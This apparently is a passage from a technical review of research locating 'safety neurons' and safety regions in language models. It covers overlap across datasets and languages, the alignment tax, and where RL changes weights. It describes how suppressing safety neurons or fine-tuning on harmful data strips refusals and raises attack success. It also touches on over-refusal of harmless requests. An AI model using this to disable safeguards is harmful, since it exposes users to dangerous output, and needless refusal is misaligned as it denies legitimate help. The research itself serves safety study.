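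Mistral-7B gave similar results. Gemma-7B behaved differently on RewardBench-Safety, which the researchers attribute to the dataset having only 740 training examples. RewardBench-Reasoning has 984, so undertraining could also have lowered some of the correlations with reasoning.

The low correlations may reflect differences in the subject and format of the training text as well as in the training objective. HH-Harmless and HH-Helpful come from the same collection and contain the same sort of conversation, while the Stack Exchange data consist of questions and answers from Stack Overflow, a programming site. A neuron that is active on code has more opportunity to change during training on code, whatever that training rewards.

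A related test kept the aligned model the same and changed only the prompts used to find the neurons. Prompts of similar types led to neurons with similar effects, and neurons found with safety prompts improved safety most. Switching from one set of safety prompts to another therefore mattered less than switching between safety and reasoning prompts. However, different neurons can have similar effects, so this result doesn't show that similar prompts found the same neurons.

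### Shared neurons and the alignment tax

Safety training often makes models less helpful, an effect researchers call the alignment tax. Chen and colleagues looked for its cause in the roughly 15,000 neurons shared by the safety and helpfulness sets. If each set had 20,000 neurons, the two sets shared three quarters of them, an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.6. Two random sets of that size in Llama-2-7B would share about 1,100 neurons.

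Two objectives can share neurons without a trade-off. Suppose one neuron's multiplier is s, and each objective's loss is the squared distance between s and that objective's optimal value. If the optimal value is 2 for both objectives, training for either one also serves the other. If it is 2 for safety and 0.5 for helpfulness, training for safety alone gives helpfulness a loss of 2.25. Training for both equally leads to s = 1.25, with a loss of about 0.56 for each. With a separate neuron for each objective, both losses could be zero. Change scores have no sign, so they cannot be used to determine whether two objectives change a shared neuron in the same direction or in opposite directions.

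Patching can. The researchers copied the activity of the shared neurons from the helpfulness-trained model into the safety-trained one, and then did the reverse:

| Model | Source of activity | Model receiving it | Change in cost (higher is less safe) | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Helpfulness-trained | Safety-trained | +9.7 | +9.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | Safety-trained | Helpfulness-trained | −12.9 | −3.5 |
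| Mistral-7B | Helpfulness-trained | Safety-trained | +7.4 | +7.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Safety-trained | Helpfulness-trained | −11.9 | −1.1 |
| Gemma-7B | Helpfulness-trained | Safety-trained | +2.8 | +2.1 |
| Gemma-7B | Safety-trained | Helpfulness-trained | −8.3 | −2.9 |

In every model, activity from helpfulness training made answers more helpful and less safe, and activity from safety training did the opposite. These values come from the 2024 version and differ somewhat from those in the revised paper. Different models graded safety and helpfulness, so a point on one scale isn't equivalent to a point on the other.

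The results suggest that the two objectives require different behavior from the same neurons, but the choice of prompts probably exaggerates the conflict. Both scores come from answers to BeaverTails prompts, and a full answer to a harmful request is almost by definition more helpful than a refusal, and also less safe. The alignment tax is a bigger concern on ordinary requests, where making a model safer need not make it less useful, so measuring helpfulness on those requests would be a better test.

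(IA)³ may also exaggerate it. Each neuron's multiplier is the same for every prompt, so training cannot directly turn a neuron up for harmful requests and down for harmless ones. Full fine-tuning can change the weights that determine when a neuron responds, which might let both objectives use the same neuron without conflict.

Reward models, which score answers during other kinds of preference training, provide some independent evidence of interference. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding helpfulness and harmless tension in reward models*, trained some reward models on helpfulness, some on harmlessness and some on both. The models trained on both often did worse than those trained on only one.

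### Which weights does reinforcement learning change?

Because (IA)³ leaves the original weights alone, these experiments measure overlap between neurons that a model uses differently after training, not between weights that training changed. Chen and colleagues say they do not know how full fine-tuning would affect their safety neurons. Wei and colleagues did measure overlap between safety and utility weights, but they chose the weights for their importance to a finished model.

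Mukherjee and colleagues looked directly at weight changes after full training with reinforcement learning, under which they include DPO. Besides comparing released models, they trained models under different conditions to see whether the same weights changed. In the table, the containment columns give the share of the smaller set that lies inside the larger one, and the IoU values follow from the published percentages:

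| What differed between the two runs | Weights changed | Containment | Containment by chance | IoU | IoU by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 36.7% and 36.7% | 60.5% | 36.7% | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| Training data | 36.7% and 14.6% | 67.1% | 36.7% | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Seed, data and algorithm | 12.9% and 23.0% | 59.1% | 23.0% | 0.27 | 0.09 |

They conclude that the starting model contains a partly transferable subnetwork. The overlap is well above chance in all three comparisons, and containment was no lower with new training data than with a new seed. One dataset contained general preferences and the other mathematics solutions, so the overlap between these runs should have been lower if the changed weights were specific to a task. The set of changed weights seems to depend heavily on the starting model. None of these runs trained for safety alone, so they don't show whether safety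 training has its own subset.

Number formats may explain part of this. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit format with two or three significant decimal digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that rounding removes any change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. For example, a weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00008 before the stored value changes. Reinforcement learning takes such small steps that rounding removes most of them. Training software often keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights in which small steps add up, but it usually takes many steps to change the 16-bit value.

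The rounding could also make unrelated runs change many of the same weights. Suppose that 40% of the weights are so large that rounding erases a typical change, and that each run changes 36.7% of all weights, chosen at random from the other 60%. Two such runs would share about 61% of their changed weights, almost exactly what Mukherjee and colleagues found for two seeds. The 40% is invented, but the example shows that random selection among the smaller weights could produce this much overlap.

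Rounding is probably only part of the explanation. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) adopts a "three-gate" theory from Zhu and colleagues, in which training takes small steps because it must keep the model's behavior close to the original. The structure left by initial training then steers those steps away from the strongest directions in each weight matrix, and BF16 rounding hides many of the tiny changes. An update can therefore change nearly all the weights in 32-bit precision but few of them in 16-bit. If the theory is right, the starting model's structure would itself make different runs change similar weights.

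The theory's first step needs qualifying, because the training data affected the share of unchanged weights much more than the explicit penalty for moving away from the starting model's behavior did. When Mukherjee and colleagues removed that penalty, the share fell only from 69.8% to 68.8%. DPO on unfamiliar text left about 7% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning on a model's own selected answers left about 91% unchanged.

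The measured share of changed weights also depends on how changes are counted. Mukherjee and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged if its value moved by no more than 0.00001, which can hide real changes in very small weights. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) used a test adapted to BF16 and found that reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning still changed fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning, but in some models it changed most of them. Mukherjee and colleagues and *Sparsity Curse* (2026) both report that the changed share grows during training, so the size of the changed region depends partly on when training stops.

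Mukherjee and colleagues have better evidence that the changed weights are sufficient for learning. They repeated training from the same starting point but let only those weights change, and the new model did slightly better on average than the fully trained one. With PRIME, a reinforcement-learning method for mathematics, 90.5% of the weights in the two models matched. Most of these matches were guaranteed, because about 77% to 80% of the weights had not changed in the full run and could not change in the restricted one. Only a little over half of the trainable weights ended at matching values. These results also don't show that training needs this particular subset, since Adewuyi and colleagues got good results from random subsets that shared almost no weights.

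The changed weights are also too widely spread to belong only to a small group of neurons. Mukherjee and colleagues found similar shares of changed weights in nearly all the matrices, although *Sparsity Curse* found more changes in the middle layers. On average, the update to a matrix had over 99% of the maximum rank, meaning that it acted in almost as many independent directions as possible. In Llama-2-7B, the matrix that leads out of an MLP block has 4,096 rows and 11,008 columns, one column per neuron. A set of 20,000 safety neurons averages 625 per layer. If training changed only their columns, the update's rank could be at most 625, or 15% of the maximum. An update with 99% of the maximum rank has to change the columns of more than 4,000 neurons.

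## Safety regions found from ten sets of harmful requests

*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* found consistent safety neurons across trials, but every trial used the same safety data. Li and colleagues varied the data by running each of four published methods for finding safety regions on ten sets of harmful requests. They then measured how much each method's ten regions overlapped. Their paper, presented at the July 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, is the most direct test so far of convergent identifiability, the requirement that different data lead to the same region.

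### Four methods and their data

SNIP and Wanda, the two scores that Wei and colleagues used, count as one method because both rank individual weights and keep the top few per cent of each matrix.

*Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method that Li and colleagues call SafeNeuron. For each harmful request, the method estimates how much the model's internal representation would change without a given neuron, meaning a row or column of a weight matrix. It then lists the highest-scoring 1,000 neurons in each query, key and value matrix of the attention blocks, and the highest-scoring 2,000 in each of two MLP matrices. A neuron belongs to the safety region only if it makes the list for every harmful request in the dataset. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, 1,000 neurons are about a quarter of a query matrix, so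 the list for any one request is still long, and the region is small mainly because a neuron must make every list. Zhao and colleagues report that the region holds under 1% of the model's parameters. Training only the safety region of Llama-3-8B-Instruct cut the average success rate of several attacks on it from 65.5% to 2.0%.

LoRA adds the product BA of two small matrices, A and B, to a weight matrix. NLSR trains A and B for safety, extrapolates beyond the trained model to exaggerate the effect, lowers the rank of the result, and keeps the 20% of entries that are largest in magnitude.

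SafeLayer looks for a run of consecutive middle layers. It first finds the layers where a model's vectors for harmful and harmless requests begin to diverge. It then multiplies all the weights in a candidate run of layers by a constant and counts how many harmless but alarming-sounding requests, such as how to kill a Python process, the model refuses. The run that changes this count most is the safety region.

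For each method, Li and colleagues used ten datasets of harmful requests. One was the dataset the method's developers had used, and the other nine were drawn from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of questions and answers labeled by kind and severity of harm. The nine matched the original in format and size, so each dataset had 128 requests for SNIP and Wanda, 200 for SafeNeuron and 2,000 for NLSR. Every dataset mixed several kinds of harm. For SNIP and Wanda, each request came with a short refusal. Li and colleagues used harmless requests from the Alpaca collection to find the utility region.

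They tested SNIP, Wanda and SafeNeuron on chat models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and NLSR on base models from the same families. They tested SafeLayer on models from the Llama, Gemma and Phi families. The largest model had 13 billion parameters.

| Method | Unit | IoU of ten safety regions | IoU after removing the utility region |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Single weight | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
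| Wanda | Single weight | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Row or column of a matrix | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | Entry of a LoRA matrix | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

The ranges cover different models and, for SNIP and Wanda, cut-offs from the top 1% to the top 9% of weights. Model size made almost no difference. With SNIP at the 1% cut-off, the IoU was 0.29 for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 0.28 for the 13B version. SafeLayer has no row because Li and colleagues could not get its second stage to work.

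They conclude that these methods pick up patterns specific to each dataset rather than a universal safety mechanism. That conclusion is stronger than the numbers in the third column support.

### What an IoU of 0.29 means for ten regions

A joint IoU counts only the weights that all ten regions contain, so a low figure can hide a good deal of agreement.

If ten regions of equal size have a joint IoU of 0.29, the weights common to all ten could make up anywhere from 31% to 80% of each region. Suppose each region has 1,000 weights. The regions could share as many as 803 weights if each region's other 197 appear in no other region. The union is then 803 + 1,970 = 2,773 weights, and 803/2,773 is 0.29. The shared set could be as small as 312 weights if each remaining weight in the union is missing from just one region.

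The overlap between pairs of regions has a narrower range. It is lowest when the weights outside the core each belong to three or four regions. If the core has 505 weights and 1,237 others are in four regions each, the joint IoU is again 0.29. Two regions then share the 505 core weights and, on average, 12/90 of the others, or 165 more. They have 670 of their 1,000 weights in common, which is a pairwise IoU of 0.50. No other arrangement gives an appreciably lower average.

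The same calculation for other results on Llama-2-7B-Chat gives:

| Region | Joint IoU | Share of each region common to all ten | Average share common to two regions, at least about |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP, top 1% | 0.29 | 31–80% | 67% |
| SNIP, top 9% | 0.42 | 45–88% | 76% |
| Wanda, top 1% | 0.57 | 60–93% | 85% |
| Wanda, top 9% | 0.72 | 74–96% | 91% |

Two random 1% regions would share 1% of their weights. Ten random regions would share none, and even at a cut-off of 9% they would have, on average, less than one weight in common out of nearly seven billion. SNIP's regions are therefore far more alike than "low to moderate overlap" suggests. Together, the ten 1% regions cover at most 2.8% of the weights, few enough for a developer to freeze them all.

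Random regions are too easy a comparison, though, because SNIP and Wanda both favor large weights. A utility region is a harder test. In Wei and colleagues' results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, a utility region and a safety region have an IoU of roughly 0.35 at a cut-off of 5%. At the same cut-off, SNIP's joint IoU of 0.36 means that pairs of safety regions have an average IoU of at least 0.57. Safety regions therefore seem to resemble each other more than they resemble a utility region.

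Part of that resemblance probably comes from the recorded answers, because both scores depend on them. All ten datasets paired their requests with refusals that Li and colleagues describe as largely uniform in meaning, while the harmless requests had ordinary answers on many subjects. Ten sets of harmless questions all answered with the same stock sentence might give equally similar regions, but nobody seems to have run this control.

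### How much of the common core serves ordinary requests

Removing the utility region lowered the IoU for every method, and the size of the drop gives a minimum for how much of the common core was also in the utility region. For SafeNeuron on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the IoU fell from 0.62 to 0.16. Suppose the ten regions together contain 100 neurons, 62 of them common to all ten. Removing only common neurons lowers the IoU fastest, but reaching 0.16 still requires removing 55 of the 62, which leaves 7 out of 45. So at least 88% of the neurons common to all ten safety regions were also in the utility region. On the other three models, the minimum is between 82% and 85%.

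NLSR's minimum is similar, at 86% to 90%. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the minimum for the top 1% of weights is 72% with Wanda and 46% with SNIP, after the top 2% of utility weights are removed.

SafeNeuron's result follows from its rule of selecting neurons that matter for every one of 200 harmful requests, since such neurons are likely to matter for nearly every request. SNIP has the smallest overlap with utility, probably because its score depends on which answer the model is giving.

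After the subtraction, the regions overlap less but still well above chance. SNIP's lowest IoU, 0.15 on the 13B model, means that two regions share on average at least half as many weights as a typical region contains. The overlap also depends little on how many utility weights are removed. With SNIP's top 1% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the IoU was 0.20 after subtracting the top 1% of utility weights and 0.17 after subtracting the top 9%. If the remaining overlap came from general-purpose weights that had narrowly missed the first cut-off, the larger subtraction should have reduced it much more.

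Subtracting the utility region also makes the safety regions look less stable. Weights that score very high on every dataset are the least likely to drop out of a region when the data changes slightly, but they often score high on harmless requests too, so the subtraction removes many of them. A larger share of the remaining weights is close to the cut-off, where small changes in score determine which weights are included. A fairer comparison would remove the same number of equally high-scoring weights from outside the utility region and check whether the IoU falls as much.

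NLSR's figures are the hardest to interpret. Its IoU on Mistral-7B was 0.01, which Li and colleagues take as a sign of strong dependence on the dataset. But different pairs of A and B can have the same product BA. For example, swapping two columns of B and the matching two rows of A leaves BA unchanged but moves the large entries in A and B. Ten training runs could therefore produce the same change to the model and still have an IoU near zero. High overlap can also mislead, because LoRA usually starts with random values in A, and runs that start with the same values may keep many of the same large entries whatever the data. Comparing the products BA would avoid the first problem and reduce the second.

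### SafeLayer's missing boundary

In the first stage of SafeLayer, all four models showed the same three phases on nine new sets of 100 harmful requests as on the original set. In the early layers, a harmful and a harmless request looked no more different than two harmless ones. The gap then widened quickly through the middle layers and levelled off. But this stage measures where a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, which models can do without safety alignment, so it does not locate refusal.

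The second stage is supposed to do that, but Li and colleagues had trouble with it before they changed any data. The published code did not include the step that decides whether an answer is a refusal, so they tried keyword matching and GPT-4, and checked both against one author's labels for 100 answers from each model. GPT-4 agreed better with the labels, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.88 to 0.98. They still could not reproduce the number of refusals that the SafeLayer paper reports for the unmodified Llama 2 model. On Phi-3, scaling the weights down should have reduced refusals to a minimum at the upper edge of the safety layers, but the minimum seemed to be at the model's last layer.

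They then repeated the search for the upper edge on two sets of 731 requests from OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless requests that models tend to refuse. On Llama 2, the number of refusals peaked several times as the run of layers grew, which does not fit a single block of safety layers. Across the datasets, the peaks fell at layers 16, 20, 24 and 29 of Llama 2 and layers 13, 16 and 28 of Llama 3. Gemma's curve on the original data was too smooth to have a clear edge, and Phi-3 had no minimum on either new dataset.

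These results are stronger evidence against SafeLayer's procedure than against the idea that refusal depends on a band of layers. The procedure scales every weight in several layers, which changes much more than refusal, and it tunes the boundary on harmless requests, so it finds layers that affect excessive caution. Using a different procedure, Orgad and colleagues traced refusal to a small range of consecutive layers and found that the production of harmful answers was spread more widely.

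### Order and topic

Li and colleagues also measured how the IoU fell as they added datasets one at a time. For SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with utility neurons removed, the result depended heavily on which dataset they added last. When they began with the original dataset and finished with one from PKU-SafeRLHF, the last step lowered the IoU by only 3.3%, and the curve seemed to be leveling off. Adding the original dataset last instead lowered the IoU by 23.7% in that step.

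The order does not affect the final figure, which was 0.19 either way, but it does affect whether the regions appear to converge. Regions found from nine samples of one collection will seem to converge, and adding a tenth sample from elsewhere can show that the result depended partly on that collection. The pairwise comparisons support this, since the IoU between the original dataset's region and any of the other nine was at least 0.10 lower than the IoU between any two of those nine.

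The final figure also implies that the nine PKU-SafeRLHF regions had a joint IoU of only about 0.25 before the original dataset was added. Most of the disagreement therefore already existed among datasets from the same source with nearly the same mix of topics.

To test the effect of topic directly, Li and colleagues built datasets that each covered a single kind of harm. They built five for SNIP and Wanda: cybercrime, drugs, endangering national security, human trafficking and violence. They built twelve for SafeNeuron, including copyright, privacy violation and mental manipulation, and had to add less severe examples to fill them. They could not find enough examples in single categories for NLSR, which needs 2,000 per dataset.

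They used an embedding model, which turns text into vectors that reflect its meaning, to measure how similar the requests in two categories were. They then correlated this similarity with the overlap between the two categories' regions. For SNIP and Wanda the correlation was 0.51 to 0.77, so kinds of harm with more similar requests had regions that overlapped more. For SafeNeuron it was 0.12 to 0.28. Removing the utility region hardly changed the correlations for SNIP and Wanda, which suggests that the link between topic and overlap does not come only from general-purpose weights.

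The evidence is weaker than it looks from the correlation coefficients alone, because five categories make only ten pairs, and the pairs are not independent, since each category appears in four of them. Even if they were independent, SNIP's correlations on Llama-2-7B-Chat could easily be due to chance, with p-values of 0.10 to 0.13. The evidence for Wanda's correlations is stronger, with p-values of about 0.01 on both Llama models. SafeNeuron's weak correlation doesn't show that it is better at finding a universal safety region, because its regions consist mostly of neurons that also matter for harmless requests, and there is little reason for such neurons to vary with the topic of a harmful request.

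### Is there a region at all?

Li and colleagues leave open whether a safety region exists. They suggest that the relevant weights may vary with the input, that the region may have no precise boundary, or that other neurons may take over when the identified ones are frozen. They also allow that a region may exist but current methods may be too unreliable to find it.

Noise clearly plays a part, because the "every request" rule in SafeNeuron magnifies small differences. If requests are independent, a neuron that makes the list for 99.5% of harmful requests has only a 37% chance of making it for all 200 in a dataset. At 99.9%, the chance is 82%. Of two neurons that are practically equal in importance, one can therefore be selected and the other not, depending on which requests are in the sample. A rule that accepted neurons important for 95% of requests would be much less sensitive to the choice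 of requests.

A larger sample would help show whether the disagreement between SNIP's regions is noise. SNIP averages its scores over 128 examples, and random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size. If regions from 12,800 examples had an IoU close to 1, most of the disagreement would be noise. If the IoU levelled off well below 1, the datasets would really identify different weights. Li and colleagues used the original sample sizes, which was the right way to test the methods as published, but their results can't separate these two explanations.

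A core with a blurred edge fits the pairwise figures for SNIP and Wanda fairly well, but it doesn't explain how agreement changes with the cut-off. If a distinct group of weights stood clearly above the rest, agreement should improve as the cut-off narrows towards that group. Instead, SNIP's IoU fell from 0.42 at 9% to 0.29 at 1%, and Wanda's fell from 0.72 to 0.57. There may be a distinct core smaller than 1%, but between 1% and 9% importance seems to fall off gradually, with no natural cut-off.

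SNIP regions share two thirds of their weights, which is hard to reconcile with there being no common region. The parts specific to safety agree less, so the absence of a common region is more plausible there. Different weights could also do the same job, as the random subsets in Adewuyi and colleagues' experiments did. Overlap figures can't show whether this happens because they don't measure what the weights do.

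The most likely explanation for these results is that different sets of harmful requests identify a broad common region, much of which handles language in general or the wording of refusals, and a less stable remainder that depends partly on the topic and partly on the sample. Li and colleagues note that they used mostly English data, a few models of moderate size and one kind of overlap measure. They describe the study as a diagnosis of how consistent the methods are, not a refutation of evidence that the methods work in particular settings.

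### Does a region for one harm control another?

Li and colleagues compared lists of weights but did not intervene on them. A researcher could test whether the differences matter by deleting the region found from requests about drugs and checking whether the model still refuses requests about cybercrime. If refusals collapsed equally for both topics, the weights on which the two regions differ would matter little. If only the refusals about drugs collapsed, refusal would depend on partly different weights for different kinds of harm, even if the regions overlapped heavily.

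The closest experiment concerns harmful answers rather than refusals. Orgad and colleagues found that pruning weights for one kind of harm also reduced harmful answers about others. They removed any examples that belonged to both kinds. For instance, when they pruned weights for malware and tested on privacy violations, they left out requests for malware that steals personal data. They also disabled refusals and began each answer for the model, so that renewed refusals could not explain the result. But the weights for refusing, producing harmful answers, explaining harm and detecting it were largely separate, so a shared mechanism for harmful answers does not imply one for refusals.

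Some evidence suggests that a region's effects on refusals extend beyond the data used to find it. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) covers ten vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The researchers used text to find safety neurons, removed them, and tested the models on harmful text requests from other sources. To separate a model's decision to refuse from its choice of words, they counted refusals both by keywords and with a judge model. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, refusals fell by 28.0 percentage points by the keyword count but only 16.5 by the judge's, so some of the apparent loss was a change of phrasing. The removal affected the decision itself in eight of the ten models, while the other two mainly stopped using stock refusal phrases.

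Those test sets come from different sources than the identification data, but they do not separate one kind of harm from another. The result makes it less likely that safety neurons are artefacts of one dataset, but the experiment with drugs and cybercrime still needs to be done. The result is also a reason to use a judge model in that experiment rather than keywords alone.

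## Safety neurons in different languages

Li and colleagues' ten sets of requests differed in topic as well as wording. Translation changes only the wording, because a request for help with fraud involves the same harm in English, Thai or Bengali. If a method finds the neurons that respond to harm, it should find much the same ones in every language. Whether it does also matters in practice, because models are usually less safe in languages with little training data. *Who Transfers Safety?* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct of 10% in English and 66% in Bengali on MultiJail, a multilingual benchmark of harmful requests.

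### Low overlap between five languages

In *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, Zhao and colleagues looked for safety neurons in three chat models, separately for English, Italian, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese. As before, a neuron counted only if it mattered for every harmful request. Typically, less than 30% of one language's safety neurons were also safety neurons in another (the one-sided overlap), and they concluded that safety does not transfer between languages.

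The overlap figures are not enough to support that conclusion. Safety neurons made up about 0.5% of all neurons, so two random sets of that size would overlap by about 0.5%, and an overlap of 25% is fifty times higher. Zhao and colleagues also used only English requests to test the effect of switching the neurons off. They could have tested transfer directly by switching off the English safety neurons and making the same requests in Thai.

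One-sided overlap is also misleading when one language has far fewer safety neurons than another. Suppose English has 2,000, Thai has 400, and they share 360. The shared neurons make up 90% of Thai's safety neurons but only 18% of English's. The second figure could not exceed 20% even if all of Thai's safety neurons were shared. Such differences in size are likely, because Zhang and colleagues found fewer safety neurons in languages where models are less safe. But a difference in size can lower only one of the two figures for each pair. If both are below 30%, most of the smaller set lies outside the larger one.

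Sampling noise is probably not the main cause of the low overlap. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the number of safety neurons fell from 8,912 with ten requests to 2,329 with 200, but then only to 2,314 with 800. Li and colleagues' joint figures for this method on ten mostly English sets of requests also imply that two regions shared at least 80% of their neurons on average. Changing the language therefore seems to reduce overlap much more than changing the requests does.

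The differences between languages may have little to do with safety, though. Most of the neurons common to Li and colleagues' ten regions also mattered for harmless requests. Neurons that handle language in general are the most likely to differ between English and Thai, and Zhao and colleagues did not remove them before comparing languages. But they report more overlap for another group of neurons, which process multilingual queries in general, and this is some evidence against this explanation.

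### Neurons shared with English

Zhang and colleagues did subtract general-purpose neurons. They scored only neurons in the attention blocks, where a neuron is again a row or column of a weight matrix, by how much removing each one changes the model's output vector on average. They used 802 harmful prompts with refusals and 1,000 ordinary prompts with normal answers, and translated both sets into each language. In each layer, they took the top 3% of neurons for the harmful prompts and discarded any that were also in the top 3% for the ordinary ones.

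A language's shared neurons are its safety neurons that are also safety neurons in English. They make up less than 0.3% of the total and differ from language to language, so they are not one universal core. The table shows how many percentage points attack success rose when the researchers suppressed different groups of neurons. AdvBench-x is a translated version of AdvBench.

| Model and benchmark | Each language's full set | Neurons shared with English | Same number of random neurons as the shared set |
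|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, AdvBench-x | 25.85 | 9.46 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B, MultiJail | 32.56 | 11.85 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench-x | 36.76 | 6.35 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MultiJail | 36.01 | 5.66 | 1.38 |

The first column averages over all the languages, and the other two leave out English. Suppressing the shared neurons had only about a sixth of the effect of suppressing the full sets in Llama and just over a third in Qwen, though Zhang and colleagues describe the effects as comparable. Suppressing the shared neurons still had a far larger effect than suppressing random ones, but most of the full sets' effect depends on neurons that a language does not share with English.

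They then trained only the English safety neurons, on English refusals and their translations. On MultiJail, attack success against Llama-3.1-8B fell from 9.8% to 2.2% in English, from 11.7% to 1.3% in Chinese, from 30.5% to 4.1% in Korean and from 65.7% to 6.0% in Bengali. When they left Bengali out of the training data, attack success in Bengali still fell from around 70% to 13% on one benchmark and 15% on the other. Training on English data alone cut average attack success on AdvBench-x from 30.2% to 7.2% in Llama but raised it from 7.8% to 42.9% in Gemma-2-9B.

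On AdvBench-x, training the same number of random neurons produced over 80% of the improvement in both Llama and Gemma, though it produced almost none on MultiJail in Qwen. This fits with Adewuyi and colleagues' success in training random subsets of weights. Many more neurons seem to be trainable for refusal than the model currently depends on, and suppression tests only for current dependence.

The published sizes also make it unclear which neurons Zhang and colleagues trained. Over 90% of the top neurons for ordinary prompts were also top neurons for harmful ones, so subtracting the shared neurons should leave less than a tenth of the original 3%. Attention matrices hold about a sixth of Llama-3.1-8B's weights, so the remaining neurons should hold under 0.05% of the model's weights. But the training changed 0.51% of the weights, about as many as the whole 3% would contain. The trained set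 may therefore include many general-purpose neurons.

### A core common to six languages

In *Safety Kernel* (October 2026), Xie, Shen and colleagues required neurons to appear in every language, not just in English and one other. A neuron here is one output of a matrix in an MLP block. They scored each neuron by adding two quantities, after putting both on a common scale within each matrix. The first is the difference in the neuron's average activity between harmful and harmless prompts, and the second is that difference divided by the neuron's usual variation. They kept the top 5,000 neurons in each of English, Chinese, Italian, Korean, Thai and Bengali, and called the neurons common to all six the safety kernel.

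The kernel contained 21% of each language's set in Qwen3-8B and 27% in Llama-3.1-8B. The joint intersection over union (IoU) of the six sets can therefore be at most about 0.18 and 0.24, which looks like poor agreement. Suppressing the kernel nevertheless had almost the same effect as suppressing each language's full set:

| Neurons suppressed | Qwen3-8B, attack success | Llama-3.1-8B, attack success |
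|---|---|---|
| None | 16.4% | 26.5% |
| Random, same number as the kernel | 17.6% | 24.2% |
| Kernel | 69.1% | 71.6% |
| Each language's full set | 76.8% | 76.4% |

Suppressing the kernel alone produced 87% of the full increase in Qwen and 90% in Llama. The other neurons may still matter, because once most refusals are gone, suppressing more neurons can add little to the increase. Suppressing the other three quarters of each set while leaving the kernel intact would help test this.

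The random neurons matched the kernel in number and in their distribution across matrices, but not in how active they were. Half of the score is a raw difference in activity, so the score favors very active neurons, and switching those off may disrupt a model more than switching off typical ones. The averages also obscure large differences between languages. Suppressing random neurons in Llama lowered attack success from 65.7% to 46.0% in Bengali but raised it from 30.5% to 41.0% in Korean.

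A second experiment is less open to the objection about disruption, because it made the models safer. Xie and colleagues recorded the kernel's average activity while a model wrote refusals in English and Chinese, then added that average to the kernel's activity when the model answered harmful requests in other languages. Average attack success fell in all three models they tested.

### Harmful training in one language

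Whether damage to safety spreads between languages is a separate question from whether safety training does. In *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*, Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmful examples in one language and tested them in nine. Unsafe answers increased in all nine, but the models could still answer ordinary questions in several languages.

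They then looked for the weights responsible. They scored each weight using a version of SNIP that replaces the weight's value with its change during fine-tuning, to estimate how much each change contributed to the harmful answers. The changes to the top 20% of weights had about the same effect as the whole fine-tune. That is a much larger share than the few per cent in most claims about safety regions.

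To compare languages, Poppi and colleagues computed the scores for one fine-tuned model using the same harmful examples in different languages. In Qwen-2, the set for the fine-tuning language shared between 50% and 91% of its weights with the set for another language, but only 36% to 37% with a set computed from harmless examples. Chance would give 20%, but the harmless set is a more useful baseline because every set depends on the same weight changes. However, the harmful examples were translations of one another, while the harmless ones had different content. Comparing the weight sets computed from harmless examples and from their translations would show how much of the difference comes from shared content.

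About 46% of the selected weights were common to all five languages in the English-trained Qwen-2 model, which is about 9% of all its weights. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers before and after English fine-tuning, and when only these common weights had their fine-tuned values:

| Test language | Before | Full fine-tune | Common weights only |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 50.8 | 31.7 |
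| Italian | 6.1 | 50.2 | 22.5 |
| Chinese | 0.0 | 48.6 | 20.0 |
| Bengali | 9.0 | 40.0 | 29.8 |
| Arabic | 3.4 | 42.5 | 23.8 |

The shared weights produced 37% to 67% of the increase, depending on the language. In the English-trained Llama model, the English set shared 98.9% of its weights with each of the French, Hindi, Russian and Tagalog sets. Poppi and colleagues suggest that Llama's internal concepts are closest to English, but that would not explain why four such different languages gave the same figure. In the French- and Hindi-trained models, the overlap was 67% to 71%, compared with 51% to 53% for harmless examples.

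More overlap did not always mean more damage. After fine-tuning on Chinese, Qwen-2 gave more unsafe answers in English than in Chinese, even though the English safety set shared only 70% of its weights with the Chinese one.

### Copying English activity into other languages

In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, Liang, Wang and Wang (2026) tried to transfer safety from English to other languages without training. They looked for safety neurons, which are MLP neurons whose activity rises on harmful requests. Amplifying the English ones made models safer in other languages, but to very different degrees. Safety neurons overlapped more among languages with a lot of training data than among languages with little, or between the two groups. They argue that amplification helps only when a language already uses neurons similar to English's.

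Their alternative is to change the weights leading into the safety neurons, so that a harmful request in another language produces the activity that it would produce in English. They choose the change ΔW that minimises

‖X_low ΔW − D‖² + γ‖X_safe ΔW‖² + λ‖ΔW‖²

X_low holds the neurons' inputs for harmful requests in the other languages, and D is the gap between the current activity and the English target. The second term penalises any effect on harmless inputs, X_safe, and the third keeps the change, ΔW, small. γ and λ set the balance between the terms. The method also limits the rank of ΔW, and the problem then has an exact solution.

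Suppose a neuron has weights (1, 1), and a harmful Bengali request gives it the input (1, 2). Its activity is 3, while the English version of the request would produce 5. A harmless request gives it the input (1, 0), which produces an activity of 1. Adding (0, 1) to the weights raises the activity for the harmful Bengali request to 5 and leaves the activity for the harmless request at 1.

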